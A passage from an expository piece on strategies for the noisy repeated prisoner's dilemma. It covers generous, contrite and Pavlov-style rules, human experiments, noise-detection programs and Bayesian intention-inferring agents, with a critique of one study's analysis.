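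An observer that distrusts reports of accidents can seem indifferent to intent in an experiment. Suppose an observer would give an accident 2 points of blame and a deliberate harm 10. If it believes a report that the harm was accidental, it assigns 2 points, 8 fewer than for a deliberate harm. If it thinks the report has only a 50% chance of being true, it assigns 6 points, 4 fewer than for a deliberate harm. An experimenter would then measure half the usual effect of intent, although the observer cares about intent equally in both cases.

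Experimenters could separate the two by adding evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's word, such as several neutral witnesses who saw him trip. This should make people who distrust claims about intent more lenient, but not people who think intent is irrelevant.

### Whose judgments an artificial observer should match

When people rate blame, they combine an inference about what the agent meant with a local rule about how much intent matters. Whether A meant to knock over B's stack does not depend on that rule. Engineers can therefore test B's inferences about intent on robots whose instructions and faults they know, without treating any population's blame ratings as the correct answer.

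How B should respond depends on local rules, and so does how other people will respond to B. If engineers trained B to match ratings from Los Angeles, it would learn that a reasonable mistake excuses nearly everything. It would then underestimate how harshly people on Yasawa would judge it for damaging someone's property because of a false inventory entry. Combining the ratings from all ten societies would not solve this, because B would learn an average weight for intent that was too low for Los Angeles and too high for Yasawa.

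B would do better to first estimate the probability of an accident and then apply the local rule. Where owners must pay for any damage their robots do, B could be almost certain that A's brake had failed and still bill A's contractor, but it would have no reason to think A more likely to be hostile.

Ratings from one population can also reflect other local habits. In a related study of several societies, people judged a harm less severely if it happened far away or long ago, or if a local leader had approved it. According to an essay from ProSocial World, urban Americans did this at least as much as people in several of the small-scale societies. If B learned to match their ratings, it might excuse A's collision because a supervisor had approved the route.

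## Forgiving strategies in repeated games with errors

Players in the noisy prisoner's dilemma cannot see whether a defection was deliberate, but they can follow a rule that copes with either possibility. Researchers have been designing such rules since the 1980s. Tit for Tat won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran early in that decade. Those games had no noise, however, and a single flipped move can ruin cooperation between two Tit for Tat players.

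### How one flipped move starts a feud

Suppose two Tit for Tat players are cooperating when noise flips player 2's move in round 2:

| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 2 | Cooperates | Defects (flipped) | 0, 5 |
| 3 | Defects | Cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 4 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 |
| 5 | Defects | Cooperates | 5, 0 |

In round 3, player 1 copies the defection it has just seen, while player 2 copies player 1's cooperation. They then swap roles every round, so each averages 2.5 points instead of 3, although neither chose to defect first.

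Only another flip can end the alternating retaliation. If it changes the next planned defection to cooperation, both players cooperate and the retaliation stops. If it changes the planned cooperation to defection, both defect and earn 1 point a round until a further flip returns them to alternating retaliation.

Let x, y and z be the long-run shares of rounds that the players spend in mutual cooperation, alternating retaliation and mutual defection. When errors are rare, the players leave mutual cooperation with a probability of about 2ε per round, because a flip of either move will do it. They return to it from alternating retaliation with a probability of about ε, because only one of the two possible flips restores cooperation. In the long run, departures and returns must balance, and the same reasoning applies to mutual defection:

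$$2\varepsilon x = \varepsilon y, \qquad 2\varepsilon z = \varepsilon y$$

The players therefore spend a quarter of their rounds in mutual cooperation, half in alternating retaliation and a quarter in mutual defection. The alternating rounds divide evenly between the two players' defections, so all four outcomes are equally common and the average payoff is

$$\frac{3 + 0 + 5 + 1}{4} = 2.25$$

Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, give this result as (R + S + T + P)/4. R is the reward for mutual cooperation (3 here), S the payoff for cooperating with a defector (0), T the temptation to defect against a cooperator (5), and P the payoff for mutual defection (1).

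The noise level cancels out of the equations, so even very rare errors eventually bring the average payoff down to 2.25. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) likewise found that Tit for Tat deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low noise levels. The noise level only determines how fast the payoff falls. In round n, a player cooperates with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ⁿ. With 1% noise, the expected payoff is 2.58 in round 50 and 2.38 in round 100. With the 10% noise of the 2005 tournament, it falls to 2.35 by round 10.

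Harsher strategies sustain less cooperation when players make errors. According to calculations in *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* (2022), two Tit for Tat players cooperate half the time when errors are rare. Two players who use Grim, which never intentionally cooperates again after a defection, eventually almost never cooperate.

### Generous Tit for Tat

A Generous Tit for Tat player always cooperates after its opponent cooperates, and cooperates with probability g after its opponent defects. The player wants g to be as high as possible without making defection profitable for the opponent.

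A player might defect once and then cooperate again, gaining T − R, or 2 points, from the defection. In the next round, the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − g, in which case the defector loses R − S, or 3 points. The defector gains nothing on average if (1 − g)(R − S) is at least T − R, which requires g to be no higher than 1/3.

The other temptation is to defect in every round. The defector then gets T whenever the generous player forgives and P otherwise, for an average of gT + (1 − g)P. This is no more than R as long as g is no higher than 1/2. Both limits must hold, so the highest safe value is

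$$g = \min\left(1 - \frac{T-R}{R-S},\ \frac{R-P}{T-P}\right) = \min\left(\frac{1}{3},\ \frac{1}{2}\right) = \frac{1}{3}$$

The formula applies to long games with rare errors. Boerlijst and colleagues use the same value, so their generous player forgives one-third of defections and retaliates against the rest. They trace the strategy to Molander and to a 1992 paper by Nowak and Sigmund.

When noise turns a cooperative move into a defection, each player in turn has a one-in-three chance of forgiving instead of retaliating, so there are two retaliations on average before cooperation resumes. Two players who both use this forgiving strategy average 2.97 points a round with 1% noise and 2.74 with 10%, compared with the 2.25 that Tit for Tat eventually earns at either level.

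The formula does not include the probability that a defection was accidental. If robot B followed this rule, it would need no opponent model, and it would treat a collision caused by a worn brake the same way as sabotage. It would have to forgive at random, since a robot that knew which collisions B would excuse could cause those deliberately. Generosity also lowers B's score when the other player is hostile. Against a constant defector, a generous player averages 0.67 points a round and the defector 2.33, whereas if the player used Tit for Tat, both would average about 1 point.

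### Contrite Tit for Tat

The economist Robert Sugden proposed a different repair in 1986, Contrite Tit for Tat, in which a player who defects by mistake accepts one retaliation without retaliating in turn. Each player is in good or bad standing. A defection is justified if the defecting player is in good standing and the other player is in bad standing. Unjustified defection puts a player in bad standing, and cooperation puts a player in good standing. A Contrite Tit for Tat player defects only when defection is justified.

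| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | Standing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Both good |
| 2 | Cooperates | Defects (flipped) | Player 2 bad |
| 3 | Defects | Cooperates | Both good |
| 4 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Both good |

In rounds 2 and 3, each player gets one payoff of 5 and one of 0, so each loses 1 point compared with two rounds of mutual cooperation. A player who defected deliberately in round 2 and then followed the rule would also lose 1 point. The rule therefore discourages deliberate defection without either player having to decide whether a particular defection was deliberate.

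The strategy works only if the players agree about what happened. Suppose that player 2 cooperates in round 2, but player 1 misreads the move as a defection. Player 1 retaliates in round 3, believing that this is justified. Player 2 knows that it cooperated, so it treats the retaliation as an unprovoked defection and retaliates in round 4. Player 1 takes this as a second unprovoked defection. The players continue to retaliate in turn, averaging 2.5 points per round, until another error interrupts the cycle.

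*Don't Look Back in Anger*, a study of cooperation between parties with conflicting accounts of their history, describes the same impasse, in which neither side will apologise because each thinks the other owes it an apology.

In the warehouse, Contrite Tit for Tat would handle errors caused by the worn brake, provided A notices that it has hit the stack. It would not handle errors caused by B's faulty camera, because A would have no reason to accept B's retaliation for a collision that never happened.

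### Win-Stay Lose-Shift

A Win-Stay Lose-Shift player, also known as Pavlov, repeats its last move if that move earned 3 or 5 points and switches if it earned 0 or 1. It therefore cooperates only if both players made the same move in the previous round.

Suppose both players use win-stay, lose-shift and are cooperating when noise flips player 2's move to defection. Player 1 gets 0 and switches to defection, while player 2 gets 5 and defects again. Both then get 1 point for defecting, so both switch back to cooperation. The strategy also recovers from a misread move. If player 1 wrongly thinks that player 2 defected, player 1 defects in the next round while player 2 cooperates. Both defect in the round after that, and then both cooperate.

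Constant defectors exploit Win-Stay Lose-Shift badly. After mutual defection, the player using it cooperates, gets 0, and goes back to defecting for one round. It averages 0.5 points per round, while the defector averages 3, the same as it would get from mutual cooperation.

Boerlijst and colleagues find that Win-Stay Lose-Shift is stable only if T + wP is less than R + wR, where w is the probability of another round. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, w would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. One round of mutual defection is too small a punishment to offset such a large temptation. In a simpler game, where cooperating costs a player c and gives the other b, *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* reports that two players can sustain Win-Stay Lose-Shift as an equilibrium, where neither gains by changing strategy alone, if b is at least twice c.

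A longer punishment solves the problem. Boerlijst and colleagues describe Prudent Pavlov, a strategy in which, after a mistaken defection, both players defect for two rounds and then resume cooperation. With the payoffs used here, it is stable if the probability of another round is above about 62%. It still recovers from misread moves, and a constant defector can exploit it only every third round. In 2017, Hilbe and colleagues studied a general family of such rules, in which players cooperate only if their moves matched in each of the last k rounds.

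The basic strategies compare as follows:

| Strategy | After one slip | After one misread move | Points per round against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | Alternating retaliation | Alternating retaliation | 1 |
| Generous Tit for Tat | Two retaliations on average | Two retaliations on average | 0.67 |
| Contrite Tit for Tat | One retaliation | Alternating retaliation | 1 |
| Win-Stay Lose-Shift | One round of mutual defection | One retaliation, then one round of mutual defection | 0.5 |

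The best choice also depends on the other players. Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared generosity, contrition and Pavlov using tournaments, simulations and theory. Generosity was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to noise, and contrition worked better when they had. Wu and Axelrod concluded that Pavlov was not robust.

### When evolution favours forgiveness

In evolutionary models, strategies that earn more become more common. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, no other strategy that starts out rare can spread.

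Errors can help cooperation survive in these models. Without errors, Tit for Tat players never defect against each other, so a newcomer who always cooperates earns as much as they do. Such newcomers can become common by chance, and defectors can then exploit them. When errors occur, every player sometimes faces a defection, and a player who responds badly to it loses points.

Robert Boyd argued in 1989 that errors allow cooperative strategies to be evolutionarily stable. But Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, point out that uncooperative strategies are stable in his framework too. Errors can keep cooperation stable once it exists, but Boyd's result doesn't explain how cooperation starts among defectors.

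Forgiving strategies differ in how well they can invade a population of defectors. Boerlijst and colleagues report that Contrite Tit for Tat does this as well as Tit for Tat. Generous Tit for Tat and Win-Stay Lose-Shift do it poorly, and need another strategy to make the population more cooperative first.

They also ran simulations that began with constant defectors and added random new strategies, with 0.1% noise. When the temptation payoff T was 5.5, 79 of 100 populations ended up with Contrite Tit for Tat or a similar strategy, and the other 21 with a related rule based on standing. When T was 3.5, 71 ended up with Contrite Tit for Tat or a similar strategy, and 20 with Win-Stay Lose-Shift or a similar strategy. The other nine got stuck with a poor strategy that averages 2 points. The simulations included no perception errors, so they probably overstate how well Contrite Tit for Tat would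 do in practice.

The order of moves also matters. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* (2022) studies players who take turns and remember only the last round. When errors are possible, stable cooperation requires them to forgive mutual defection at random, with a probability that depends on the payoffs and the error rate. Even then, none of these strategies is evolutionarily stable. Boerlijst and colleagues found that Contrite Tit for Tat is evolutionarily stable when players take turns. The results are compatible because Contrite Tit for Tat tracks each player's standing, which still identifies who started a long run of alternating defections when any fixed number of remembered moves would not.

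A longer memory also lets players forgive without becoming easy to exploit. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (2020) checked all 1.84 × 10¹⁹ deterministic strategies that remember three rounds. About 7 trillion of them, or one in 2.6 million, restore cooperation after an error and never let an opponent come out ahead in the long run. Among the 4.3 trillion that met one further requirement, the most common path back to cooperation was for the wronged player to retaliate once and the offender not to retaliate in turn, as in Contrite Tit for Tat. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) characterises strategies that respond to an opponent's last n moves and can sustain full cooperation in equilibrium. These strategies work even against opponents with longer memories.

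Tournament results are less favourable to forgiveness. In *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, Glynatsi and Knight (2020) ran 45,686 tournaments, each with a random selection from 195 strategies. Their overall ranking for noisy games is misleading because the noise level ranged from 0 to 100%, and above 50% a strategy mostly does the opposite of what its designer intended. In the 5,661 noisy tournaments with less than 50% noise, the top 15 included Grudger, which never forgives a defection, and Defector, which always defects, but not Tit for Tat or its generous and contrite versions.

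The noise levels and the opponents probably explain this. Half of those tournaments had more than about 25% noise. At 25%, choosing to cooperate raises the chance that a Tit for Tat opponent cooperates in the next round only from 37.5% to 62.5%, so a player gains little by cooperating. Many of the 195 strategies also respond weakly or not at all to the other player's moves, and defecting scores higher against those. A forgiving strategy does best when errors are fairly rare and the other players reward cooperation.

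### What people do when moves can flip

Fudenberg and colleagues had 384 people at Harvard play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money. Each round had a 7/8 chance of being followed by another, so games lasted about eight rounds on average. A player who cooperated lost 2 points and gave the other player 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the session. In the main sessions, each move had a 1/8 chance of being flipped by noise. In other sessions, all with the 8-point benefit, the chance was 1/16 or zero. Players learned when their own move had been flipped, but they saw only the other player's executed move, not the intended one.

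The researchers then estimated which mixture of strategies best explained the last four games of each session. They called a strategy lenient if it did not retaliate after a first defection, and forgiving if it returned to cooperation after punishing someone. They counted unconditional cooperation as both.

| Benefit ÷ cost | Error rate | Cooperative moves | Lenient strategies | Forgiving strategies |
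|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1/8 | 32% | 18% | 31% |
| 2 | 1/8 | 49% | 62% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 1/8 | 61% | 60% | 44% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 59% | 63% | 57% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 82% | 82% | 78% |
| 4 | 0 | 78% | 40% | 53% |

With a ratio of 1.5, constant defection is the only equilibrium, and it also earned the most. With the higher ratios, most people used lenient strategies, and the highest-earning strategy in use was always lenient. With a ratio of 4 and an error rate of 1/8, for example, a player who defected only after two defections in a row could expect 29.7 points per game, compared with 21.0 for a constant defector. Yet an estimated 23% of players in those sessions always defected. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that these players rarely tried cooperating and so never learned that cooperating earned more.

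Lenient players did not always forgive. With a ratio of 2, the most common strategy, at 28%, was to tolerate two bad rounds in a row but defect permanently after a third. Such a player rarely mistakes a single error for hostility, but will stop cooperating for good if errors spoil three rounds in a row.

The 40% for games without errors overstates how lenient people were, because 24 percentage points of it come from unconditional cooperators. Two cooperative players never see a defection in these games, so it is hard to tell who would have tolerated one. By a more direct measure, people kept cooperating after their partner's first defection 42% of the time without errors, 77% with an error rate of 1/16 and 66% with a rate of 1/8.

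Hardly anyone seems to have used Win-Stay Lose-Shift, even when the payoffs made it an equilibrium. Fudenberg and colleagues had guessed that people would find it odd to cooperate right after both sides had defected, as the strategy requires. They did not include Contrite Tit for Tat among their 20 candidate strategies, so the experiment cannot show how many people accepted retaliation for their own flipped moves.

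FORRT's atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat the experiment in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, from 2016, and records it as successful. Van Lange and colleagues found that noise made people cooperate less with a partner who played strict Tit for Tat, and they recommend generosity as the remedy.

A lenient strategy doesn't require a player to infer intent, but many people in the Harvard experiment said they had tolerated a first defection because they assumed it was an error. They were somewhat less lenient when the error rate was 1/8 than when it was 1/16, although we might expect the opposite if they did reason this way. Fudenberg and colleagues call this result surprising and don't explain it.

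One possible reason is that an estimated 23% of players were uncooperative at the error rate of 1/8, compared with 11% at 1/16. With those shares as the prior, Bayes' rule gives a 68% probability that a first-round defection came from an uncooperative player at 1/8, and 65% at 1/16. The additional uncooperative players offset the additional errors, so a player who reasoned this way would have had no more reason to excuse a defection at 1/8 than at 1/16.

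## Inferring the intended move behind an observed defection

Generous and Contrite Tit for Tat keep errors from ruining cooperation without estimating what the other player meant to do. In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025) describe strategies such as Tit for Tat and Win-Stay Lose-Shift as inflexible automata because they cannot infer what another player intends. A player that could infer intentions would excuse slips and retaliate only against deliberate defections. One experiment suggests how much that would help, because it showed players each other's intended moves.

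### When players can see each other's intentions

Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, changed the Harvard experiment from *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* in only one way: after every round, players learned both the move their partner had chosen and the move that took place. The error rate was still 1/8. The benefit of cooperating was 1.5 times the cost for 44 players and 4 times the cost for 40.

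The table shows how often people chose to cooperate in the last four games of each session, compared with games that hid intentions and games that had no errors:

| Benefit ÷ cost | Errors, intentions hidden | Errors, intentions shown | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 32% | 60% | 49% |
| 4 | 59% | 75% | 78% |

Showing intentions restored cooperation to roughly its level in games without errors. All the hidden-intention data came from the earlier experiment, and each new condition had only two sessions, so differences between the groups of people could explain some of the gap.

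At the lower ratio, part of the gain comes from better incentives. Constant defection is the only equilibrium when intentions are hidden, but when they are visible, two players can sustain cooperation by ignoring executed moves and punishing only intended defections. Suppose half the population cooperates until someone intends to defect and then defects forever, while the other half always defects. Rand and colleagues calculate that the first strategy earns 0.41 points a round and the second 0.27. Reliably inferring intent therefore helps the player who does it, and also makes cooperation more rewarding for partners who know that their accidental defections won't be punished.

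Most players excused slips. When a partner's intended and executed moves differed, players' next moves matched the intended move 82% of the time. An estimated 77% of players at the lower ratio and 69% at the higher one used strategies that ignored executed moves. By contrast, Rand and colleagues report that nobody in the one-round trembling-hand game responded to intentions alone.

The players who took executed moves into account responded differently at the two ratios. At the lower ratio, about 15% were punitive. They defected for two rounds if their partner had meant to defect, even if the move came out as cooperation, or had defected by accident two rounds running. At the higher ratio, about 19% were tolerant. They retaliated only if their partner had both meant to defect and done so.

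The evidence for the punitive group is firmer. At the lower ratio, people were reliably less likely to cooperate after an accidental defection than after a successful attempt to cooperate. At the higher ratio, they cooperated 36% of the time after a failed attempt to defect and 28% after a successful one, a difference that could be due to chance.

Rand and colleagues offer two explanations for punishing accidents. Some people may dislike earning less than their partner, whatever the cause. Others may worry that a partner who defected by accident will expect retaliation and start defecting first. If the second explanation is right, better inference might not end feuds, because a player could know that a defection was accidental and still retaliate. Players showed no sign of learning to ignore accidents as the session went on. The share who used both intentions and outcomes rose from 9% to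 19% at the lower ratio and from 4% to 19% at the higher one.

Showing players their partner's intentions also made their strategies simpler. At least about three-quarters of the cooperative strategies then depended on at most the previous round, compared with 43% when intentions were hidden. People seem to consider earlier rounds partly to work out what their partner intended.

Judgments of intent also depend on how the experimenter describes the noise. In a follow-up, 96 online participants rated how intentional a bad result was when the player had chosen the cooperative option. The average rating was 2.27 out of 7 when the instructions described an error that changed the move, and 3.33 when they described the player as choosing between two lotteries. The dice in the trembling-hand game resemble lotteries, which may help explain why people punished unlucky rolls there.

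### Waiting to see whether a deviation persists

Players usually have to infer intentions from executed moves. Au and Nau's program for the 2005 tournament did this by learning the other player's habits, a method they call symbolic noise detection.

The program's opponent model has four rules, one for each possible result of the previous round. For example, one rule might be that the other player cooperates after both have cooperated. The program initially assumes that the other player uses Tit for Tat. When the other player responds to a situation the same way several times in a row, the program treats that response as a fixed rule. It then searches ahead for the moves that will earn it the most if the rules hold.

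If the other player breaks a fixed rule, the program counts a violation but keeps playing as if the rule held. If the other player follows the rule in the same situation before the count passes a threshold, the program resets the count to zero and treats the earlier deviation as noise. Once the count passes the threshold, the program treats the other player's behaviour as changed and starts to learn new rules. The best-performing version used a threshold of four.

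Au and Nau could have let the program keep a running average of the other player's behaviour, but they worried about errors that come close together. An average that gives recent rounds more weight can absorb one odd move, while two or three in quick succession may change it enough to end cooperation. Such clusters are common in long games. Let Xₙ be the probability that noise flips a player's move in two consecutive rounds at some point in n rounds. Then

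$$X_n = \varepsilon\,\big(\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)X_{n-2}\big) + (1-\varepsilon)X_{n-1}, \qquad X_0 = X_1 = 0$$

If the first round has an error, either the second does too, which completes a pair of errors, or the search starts again with n − 2 rounds left. If the first round has no error, the search starts again with n − 1 rounds left. At 10% noise, any two consecutive rounds have only a 1% chance of both containing errors, but 200 rounds contain 199 such pairs, so X₂₀₀, the chance of at least one pair of consecutive errors, is 0.84. Over the same 200 rounds, the chance of three errors in a row is 0.16, and of four in a row 0.018.

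The players in the tournament also did not know when noise had flipped their own moves. Au and Nau (2006), in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, give an example in which player 1 chooses to cooperate, player 2 chooses to defect, and noise turns player 1's move into a defection. Player 2 sees two defections, while player 1 believes that it cooperated and that player 2 exploited it. Contrition is little use here, because a player cannot accept punishment for a slip it doesn't know about. The program therefore has to treat justified retaliation like noise, tolerating it for a while and waiting for it to stop.

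The tournament had 165 entrants, including nine versions of the program. Seven of these finished in the top ten, and the best came third with an average of 408 points per 200-round game. Each of the two programs ahead of it had a team of accomplice programs that sacrificed their own scores to raise its score. Tit for Tat averaged 388 points and came 33rd. Tit for Two Tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, scored almost the same and came 30th.

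Results against the 105 programs that had no accomplices suggest why the method scored better:

| Program | Both cooperated | It cooperated, the other defected |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 33% | 20% |
| Tit for Two Tats | 55% | 20% |
| Best noise-detecting program | 54% | 15% |

The noise-detecting program achieved mutual cooperation about as often as the more forgiving of the two simple strategies, but other players exploited it less often. It could tolerate a run of accidental defections from a reliable partner without being as tolerant of everyone. Au and Nau acknowledge that a player who usually cooperates but occasionally defects on purpose could exploit this.

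The method also depends on the other player having regular habits. In *Symbolic Noise Detection in the Noisy Iterated Chicken Game*, Au, Kraus and Nau tested a simplified version on programs that 37 students had written for two other games. This version was a filter between each program and the moves it observed. When a move broke an established pattern, the filter immediately treated it as noise and passed the opposite move to the program.

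In Chicken, where each player does best by standing firm while the other gives way, 71% of these corrections were right. In the Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, 59% were right. The filter raised most programs' scores in both games, but some did worse with it, especially in the Battle of the Sexes. Au and colleagues think the filter was less accurate in that game because the programs changed their patterns of play more often.

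### Treating the intended move as a hidden state

Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, built an agent that calculates the probability that a defection was accidental, which Au and Nau's program does not do. They compared it with an agent that treats the last pair of executed moves as the state of the game. That agent can learn that defections sometimes follow cooperation, but it has no variable for whether its partner meant to cooperate and defected by accident.

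The new agent treats the intended moves as hidden states and the executed moves as noisy observations of them, which makes the game a partially observable Markov decision process. If both players intend to cooperate at 10% noise, the agent observes two cooperative moves 81% of the time, a lone defection by each player 9% of the time, and two defections 1% of the time. The agent has these probabilities from the start, but it must learn how the other player's intentions change from round to round by counting how often each pair of intentions seems to follow another.

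The agent then uses active inference to plan several rounds ahead, favoring plans that should earn points or reveal something about the other player's current intention or usual responses. The comparison agent plans in the same way, so the two differ mainly in what each treats as the state.

### When one defection is forgivable

Suppose both players have been intending to cooperate, and the agent gives a probability of p to the other player intending to cooperate again. It then sees a defection. The other player either meant to cooperate and slipped, with probability εp, or meant to defect and succeeded, with probability (1 − ε)(1 − p). By Bayes' rule,

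$$P(\text{meant to cooperate} \mid \text{defected}) = \frac{\varepsilon p}{\varepsilon p + (1-\varepsilon)(1-p)}$$

A slip is the likelier explanation when εp is greater than (1 − ε)(1 − p). Multiplying out the right-hand side gives

$$\varepsilon p > 1 - \varepsilon - p + \varepsilon p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p > 1 - \varepsilon$$

The agent should attribute a single defection to noise only if it estimates that intended defections are rarer than slips. The observer in the opening section assumed that 90% of agents were friendly and that noise flipped 5% of moves. Because 90% is below the 95% needed to favor an accident, it put the probability of hostility at 68%.

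The same condition applies to the filter that Au and colleagues tested. At 10% noise, a move that contradicts the filter's prediction is more likely to be a slip than intended only if the filter predicts intended moves correctly more than 90% of the time. Its predictions were right 96% of the time in Chicken and 93% in the Battle of the Sexes. If those figures refer to intended moves, Bayes' rule implies that 73% and 60% of its corrections should have been right, close to the 71% and 59% they measured.

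Mahadew and Shock had two copies of their agent play each other for 5,000 rounds, with the usual payoffs, and repeated this 30 times at each noise level. They recorded the average value of p after 500 rounds:

| Noise level | Value of p needed | Value of p learned | Chance that a defection was a slip | Share of rounds with mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.954 | 52% | 0.80 |
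| 10% | 0.90 | 0.907 | 52% | 0.60 |
| 15% | 0.85 | 0.761 | 36% | 0.25 |

The agents could just forgive a defection at 5% and 10% noise, but not at 15%. Some of the fall in cooperation is unavoidable, because even two players who always mean to cooperate would achieve mutual cooperation in only 90%, 81% and 72% of rounds, respectively. But the drop from 0.60 to 0.25 between 10% and 15% noise is far larger than noise alone would produce.

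The average margins at the two lower noise levels are less than one percentage point, so the agents in some runs probably fell below the threshold. Mahadew and Shock report that runs at intermediate noise levels tended to end in either cooperation or collapse.

A threshold of one half also gives the two possible errors equal weight. In the opening section, wrongly ending cooperation lost 2 points a round, while wrongly tolerating a defector lost 1. With those losses, forgiving is worthwhile whenever the chance of a slip is above one-third, so the 36% chance at 15% noise would be enough. The agents choose their moves by expected points and information, so the rule p > 1 − ε explains when they regard a defection as deliberate but does not by itself determine what they do next.

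### Other opponents and another game

Against Tit for Tat, the intention-inferring agent did better than the comparison agent at all but the highest noise levels, and its cooperation never collapsed. From roughly round 15 to round 25, it tested how the other player responded to cooperation, and then it cooperated about 90% of the time. At 10% noise, both players cooperated in 70% of rounds. When Mahadew and Shock removed the value of information from the agent's planning, mutual cooperation never exceeded 20% of rounds at any noise level above zero, because the agent no longer explored enough to discover that cooperation was beneficial.

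Both agents learned to defect against Win-Stay Lose-Shift, which earns as much against that strategy as mutual cooperation does. The comparison agent scored slightly higher because it stopped cooperating slightly sooner.

Mahadew and Shock also tried the Stag Hunt. Two players who both hunt a stag get 4 points each. A player who hunts the stag alone gets 1. A player who hunts a hare gets 3 if the other hunts the stag and 2 if both hunt hares. The advantage of inferring intentions largely disappeared in this game. The intention-inferring agent was slightly ahead when each agent played a copy of itself at low noise, but the comparison agent did slightly better against Tit for Tat, and neither agent collapsed suddenly.

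Mahadew and Shock attribute this to the lack of temptation in the Stag Hunt, where nobody gains by defecting against a cooperating partner. A player still has to predict its partner's move, because hunting the stag is the better choice only if the partner is more than 50% likely to join in. But if it can predict that move, it has little need to know whether a past failure to cooperate was deliberate exploitation or an error.

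### Why mutual inference collapses

When two intention-inferring agents play each other, an accidental defection can lead both to defect on purpose. Suppose noise flips agent 2's move from cooperation to defection, and agent 1 wrongly concludes that the defection was deliberate and chooses to defect in response. Agent 2 then correctly concludes that agent 1 meant to defect, so it retaliates too.

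Each retaliation also enters the agents' counts of how intentions change, which lowers p and makes the next slip harder to forgive. After an agent has deliberately defected against a cooperating partner, its learned estimate of the chance that the partner will cooperate next is only 62% at 10% noise, and it would need 90% to excuse another defection. The agents' interest in information can sometimes help them recover, because they have little experience of these situations and may try cooperating to see what happens. More noise makes recovery harder, since at least one player's move is flipped in 19% of rounds at 10% noise and in 28% at 15%.

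Tit for Tat breaks this cycle because its rule never changes. It may retaliate once, but it does not become more suspicious. The comparison agents hold no hypothesis about intentions that they could abandon, so their cooperation declines gradually. In trial games with the same settings for both types, pairs of intention-inferring agents both cooperated in 74% of rounds at 10% noise, compared with 57% for the comparison agents. At 15% noise, the intention-inferring agents did worse, with 35% compared with 46%.

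Mahadew and Shock attribute the collapse to accurate inference by both agents. Their other results suggest that it also depends heavily on how the agents learn. In the main experiment, agents built a new model from their counts every 50 rounds. In trial games at 5% noise, agents that planned five rounds ahead achieved mutual cooperation 82% of the time when they updated every 50 rounds, but only 16% when they updated every 5. Frequent updates let a short run of bad luck change p before enough evidence has built up.

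The agents' initial expectations also matter. When Mahadew and Shock had both agents initially expect the other to reciprocate, mutual cooperation at 15% noise rose from 26% to 71%, close to the maximum possible with that much noise. An initial expectation of defection lowered it to 14%. The collapse is therefore avoidable at this noise level, at least when both agents start by expecting reciprocation.

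Two Generous Tit for Tat players, which forgive defections at random, average 2.74 points a round at 10% noise and 2.64 at 15%. Two intention-inferring agents with no initial assumption about each other did worse, averaging 2.69 and 2.11. When they expected reciprocity, they averaged 2.87 and 2.81, better than Generous Tit for Tat at both noise levels.

### Problems with the comparison and the explanation

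Only the intention-inferring agent was told the true noise level. Mahadew and Shock acknowledge this and argue that an agent with no variable for intentions couldn't use that information. But they report that a comparison agent whose starting assumptions reflected the noise recovered much of the advantage, although it learned less accurately. Some of the benefit therefore comes from knowing how often errors happen, and the experiment doesn't establish how much. A real observer would usually have to estimate the error rate too.

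The result against Tit for Tat is also a weak test of inference. At 10% noise, a player that always intends to cooperate averages 2.64 points a round against Tit for Tat without inferring anything. In the 1,000-round trial games that Mahadew and Shock used to choose their settings, both chosen agents averaged 2.57. Their longer games showed a clearer gap, but an agent mainly needs to learn that cooperating with Tit for Tat leads to higher scores.

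The explanation of the collapse has more serious problems. Mahadew and Shock extend the forgiveness condition to an agent that considers h rounds at once. It compares two hypotheses. In one, the other player meant to cooperate in every round, which has a prior of pʰ. In the other, the player meant to defect in every round, and this receives all the remaining probability, 1 − pʰ. The largest number of defections that the agent can put down to noise is then

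$$k^* = \left\lfloor \frac{1}{2}\left(h + \frac{\ln\left(p^h/(1-p^h)\right)}{\ln\left((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon\right)}\right)\right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With h = 5 and the learned values of p, the formula gives 2.73, 2.61 and 2.19 before rounding at the three noise levels, so the agent can excuse two defections in five rounds at each. Mahadew and Shock conclude that the agents could still recognise slips at 15% noise. On their account, cooperation collapses because p⁵, the chance of five cooperative intentions in a row, falls from 0.79 and 0.61 to 0.26.

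Their main results and the formula both give a threshold of two. But a table in their appendix, covering all nine combinations of the three values of p and the three noise levels, gives a threshold of one in eight cases and two in the other. Recalculating all nine from the formula gives two every time, so the table is wrong.

Mahadew and Shock use that table to argue that their very coarse hostile hypothesis does no harm. At 15% noise, it assigns a prior of 74% to a player who means to defect in all five rounds. If each intention is independent and cooperative with probability 0.761, the chance of five intended defections is less than one in a thousand. A player is far more likely to mean to defect once or twice, and a single observed defection is much better evidence of that than of constant hostility.

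The appendix also describes a fuller test that allows for such players. After k defections in five rounds, the probability that the other player meant to cooperate throughout is

$$\left(\frac{\varepsilon p}{d}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,p}{1-d}\right)^{5-k}, \qquad d = \varepsilon p + (1-\varepsilon)(1-p)$$

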